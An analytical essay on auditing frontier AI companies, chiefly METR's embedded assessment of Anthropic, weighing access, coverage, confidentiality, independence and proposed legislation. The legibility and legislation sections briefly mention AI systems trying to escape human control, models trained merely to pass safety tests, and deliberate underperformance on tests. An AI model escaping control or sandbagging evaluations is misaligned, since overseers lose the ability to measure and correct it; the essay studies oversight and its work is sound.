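A first-level audit lasts for a limited time, concentrates on particular systems and relies heavily on the company's statements. At the second level, auditors see more private information, look at the company's practices as a whole and rely less on its statements. The requirements increase up to the fourth level, where checking is continuous and would expose a company actively trying to deceive its auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier companies and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

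They consider the highest level not yet feasible. To rule out deception, auditors must be able to detect computers the company hasn't disclosed and records it has altered, which takes equipment like the network taps described earlier. That equipment is still unproven, and no auditing organisation has the staff to run it continuously at several companies.

METR's assessment of Anthropic probably falls between the first two levels. It drew on a great deal of private information, but it addressed one question, lasted eleven weeks and used the company's own measurements. The accord does not specify a level, so even the most superficial audit might satisfy it.

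### How the arrangements do on the six conditions

#### Access

The access Anthropic gave outside evaluators is its defenders' best argument. METR called the access "unprecedented", and it exceeded what the evaluators had expected. No American law required it. The European Commission can request access to general-purpose models, but that is less than keeping a team of evaluators inside the company.

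Critics reply that Anthropic can withdraw the access whenever it likes. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026) argues that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests from METR. Publicity offers some protection, since Anthropic would have to explain why it had expelled evaluators it had publicly invited. That would probably deter it from expelling METR over one bad review, but perhaps not if billions of dollars depended on the next model. The condition is met for now at one company, and the other signatories have promised less.

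#### Coverage

Six people cannot watch a company with thousands of employees. Fifteen interviews would reach less than 1% of a staff of 2,000, though METR presumably chose people who knew about the subject. The assessment also covered only one kind of risk. If Anthropic had trained a model on rented computers and told only a few people, the evaluators might have missed it, just as examiners at JPMorgan missed the trades in London. Embedded evaluators might still hear about such a project in casual conversation, which is an advantage over an auditor who visits once a year. Outside evaluators cover less at other AI companies than at Anthropic.

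#### Confidentiality

METR holds the secrets of several competing companies, so a leak could be very damaging. METR (2026) describes a system with six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. The system seems to satisfy the companies, which keep inviting METR back.

METR (2026) reports security incidents that it calls near-misses. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a large bill. In May other attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had mistakenly exposed. METR believes that the attackers obtained no sensitive information. Evaluators with employee-like access to several leading laboratories would be an even more attractive target for foreign intelligence services.

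For now the condition holds from the companies' point of view. The cost falls on readers, who do not see the redacted evidence.

#### Legibility

Legibility is probably the weakest of the six. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies seldom make standard safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and even a good score on a test of this may show only that the model was trained to pass it.

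More staff and a longer stay would help outside evaluators, but they also need to know what compliance looks like. In METR's assessment, the team had excellent access and a question that sounds numerical, but still disagreed about the answer. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

#### Correspondence

One success was that Anthropic gave METR the dates on which unreleased models became available to most of its staff, so METR could study the models the company was using in its research. An outsider who watches only product launches may miss better models that employees have been using for months.

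However, METR apparently relied on Anthropic's assurance that each score came from the model named beside it. Early methods exist for proving which model is running, but METR worked from records and interviews. This matters less while Anthropic has little reason to falsify the scores, and would matter much more if a high score could bar the company from training its next model.

#### Independence

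Nearly all of METR's evidence came from Anthropic, the company under inspection, but it would have been hard to fake. Anthropic would have had to invent consistent figures for test scores, staffing and computing power, then coach about fifteen people to tell the same story. Their accounts differed more than coached ones would have. One researcher named hiring as probably the biggest cause of the acceleration, and the staff had no consensus on how much of it was due to AI.

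METR is financially independent of Anthropic but close to it socially. METR disclosed, in a passage that Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, who may not audit people they have lived with or dated. That is a fair objection to relying on METR alone. But METR has twice published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, and the evaluators Gyges would prefer, who have the necessary skill but no friends in the industry, may be very hard to find.

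It is also unclear which result Anthropic would have wanted. An inspector can usually believe a company's bad news, but rapid progress, though bad for safety, is also attractive to investors. It also supported the argument for slowing down that Amodei had already made in public, so Anthropic could have benefited from an inflated figure. The public risk report leaned towards a smaller number, which makes deliberate exaggeration less likely.

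### What legislation would change

None of the evaluators can stop a company from doing something dangerous. Gyges treats this as decisive, and the defenders do not really dispute it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation, regrets the redactions but would rather have a redacted report than none. He also wants Congress to subpoena the company for the full version.

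In November 2026, Amodei proposed turning the voluntary arrangements into law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and wider measures to pace progress. He presents it as an early outline, and Anthropic has begun to follow parts of it voluntarily.

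A legal duty to admit evaluators would improve access more than any other measure. A company could no longer end an inspection because it disliked the findings, and refusing access would be a breach with a stated penalty. The duty would also apply to competitors, whereas at present only the companies that let evaluators in bear the risk of leaks and embarrassment.

Legislators could make evaluators more independent as well, but only by deciding who chooses and pays them. The system tested in Gujarat is an obvious model, though qualified evaluators are scarce. A law could also require companies to show a government office everything they redact from the public version, so that the office could say whether the redacted evidence supports the published conclusion.

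A law would do much less for legibility. Suppose Congress forbade any company to improve its models at more than twice the rate of 2024 and 2025. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, and its central estimate was 1.9 times that rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Neither the evaluators nor a prosecutor could have told from those figures whether the company was within the limit. Amodei may have a different measure in mind, and a limit on the computing power used in a single training run, for example, would be far easier to check. A law that punishes high scores would also give companies a reason to make their models do badly on the tests.

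Anthropic would be among the companies inspected under this law, and a company that helps write the rules may favour ones it already meets. That gives legislators reason to examine the details closely, but less reason to reject the principle, because making evaluators compulsory would take away Anthropic's power to end the inspection.

### How far a rival state could rely on this

Suppose the United States and China had promised each other to limit AI development, and METR reported from inside Anthropic that the company was complying. A Chinese official would have reason to doubt the report, because METR is an American organisation, Anthropic invited it in, and Anthropic could remove the evidence before publication. The companies also agreed their audit deadlines with a task force whose chairman runs American intelligence. An American official would have similar doubts about a Chinese evaluator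 in a Chinese laboratory.

The formula for a clean result shows roughly how much these doubts matter. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% suspicion of a breach, and the evaluators have a 60% chance of finding one inside the company. If the reader trusts them to report it, a clean report lowers the suspicion to 29%. If the Chinese official thinks there is a 40% chance that the evaluators would keep quiet or be overruled, the suspicion falls only to 39%. If the official also thinks that half of all possible breaches would happen somewhere else, such as a military laboratory, it falls only to 45%. Better evaluators would hardly help then, because most of the remaining doubt concerns their loyalty and the places they never see.

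A rival government would believe unwelcome findings more readily than reassuring ones. Beijing has good reason to believe METR's conclusion that Anthropic is speeding up, because it came from Americans and fits what the companies' released models can do. But that conclusion is more likely to make a rival government hurry than to reassure it.

Embedded evaluators could still help with an agreement between states, because they are learning which records matter and which questions employees can answer. That knowledge would save time if governments ever negotiated inspections of each other's laboratories. Each government would then want its own inspectors, or equipment that both sides had built and checked. It would also need to protect its companies' secrets during inspections. Anthropic did not let American readers see most of METR's best evidence because other developers might learn from it,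 and it would have far more reason to keep that evidence from a Chinese inspector.
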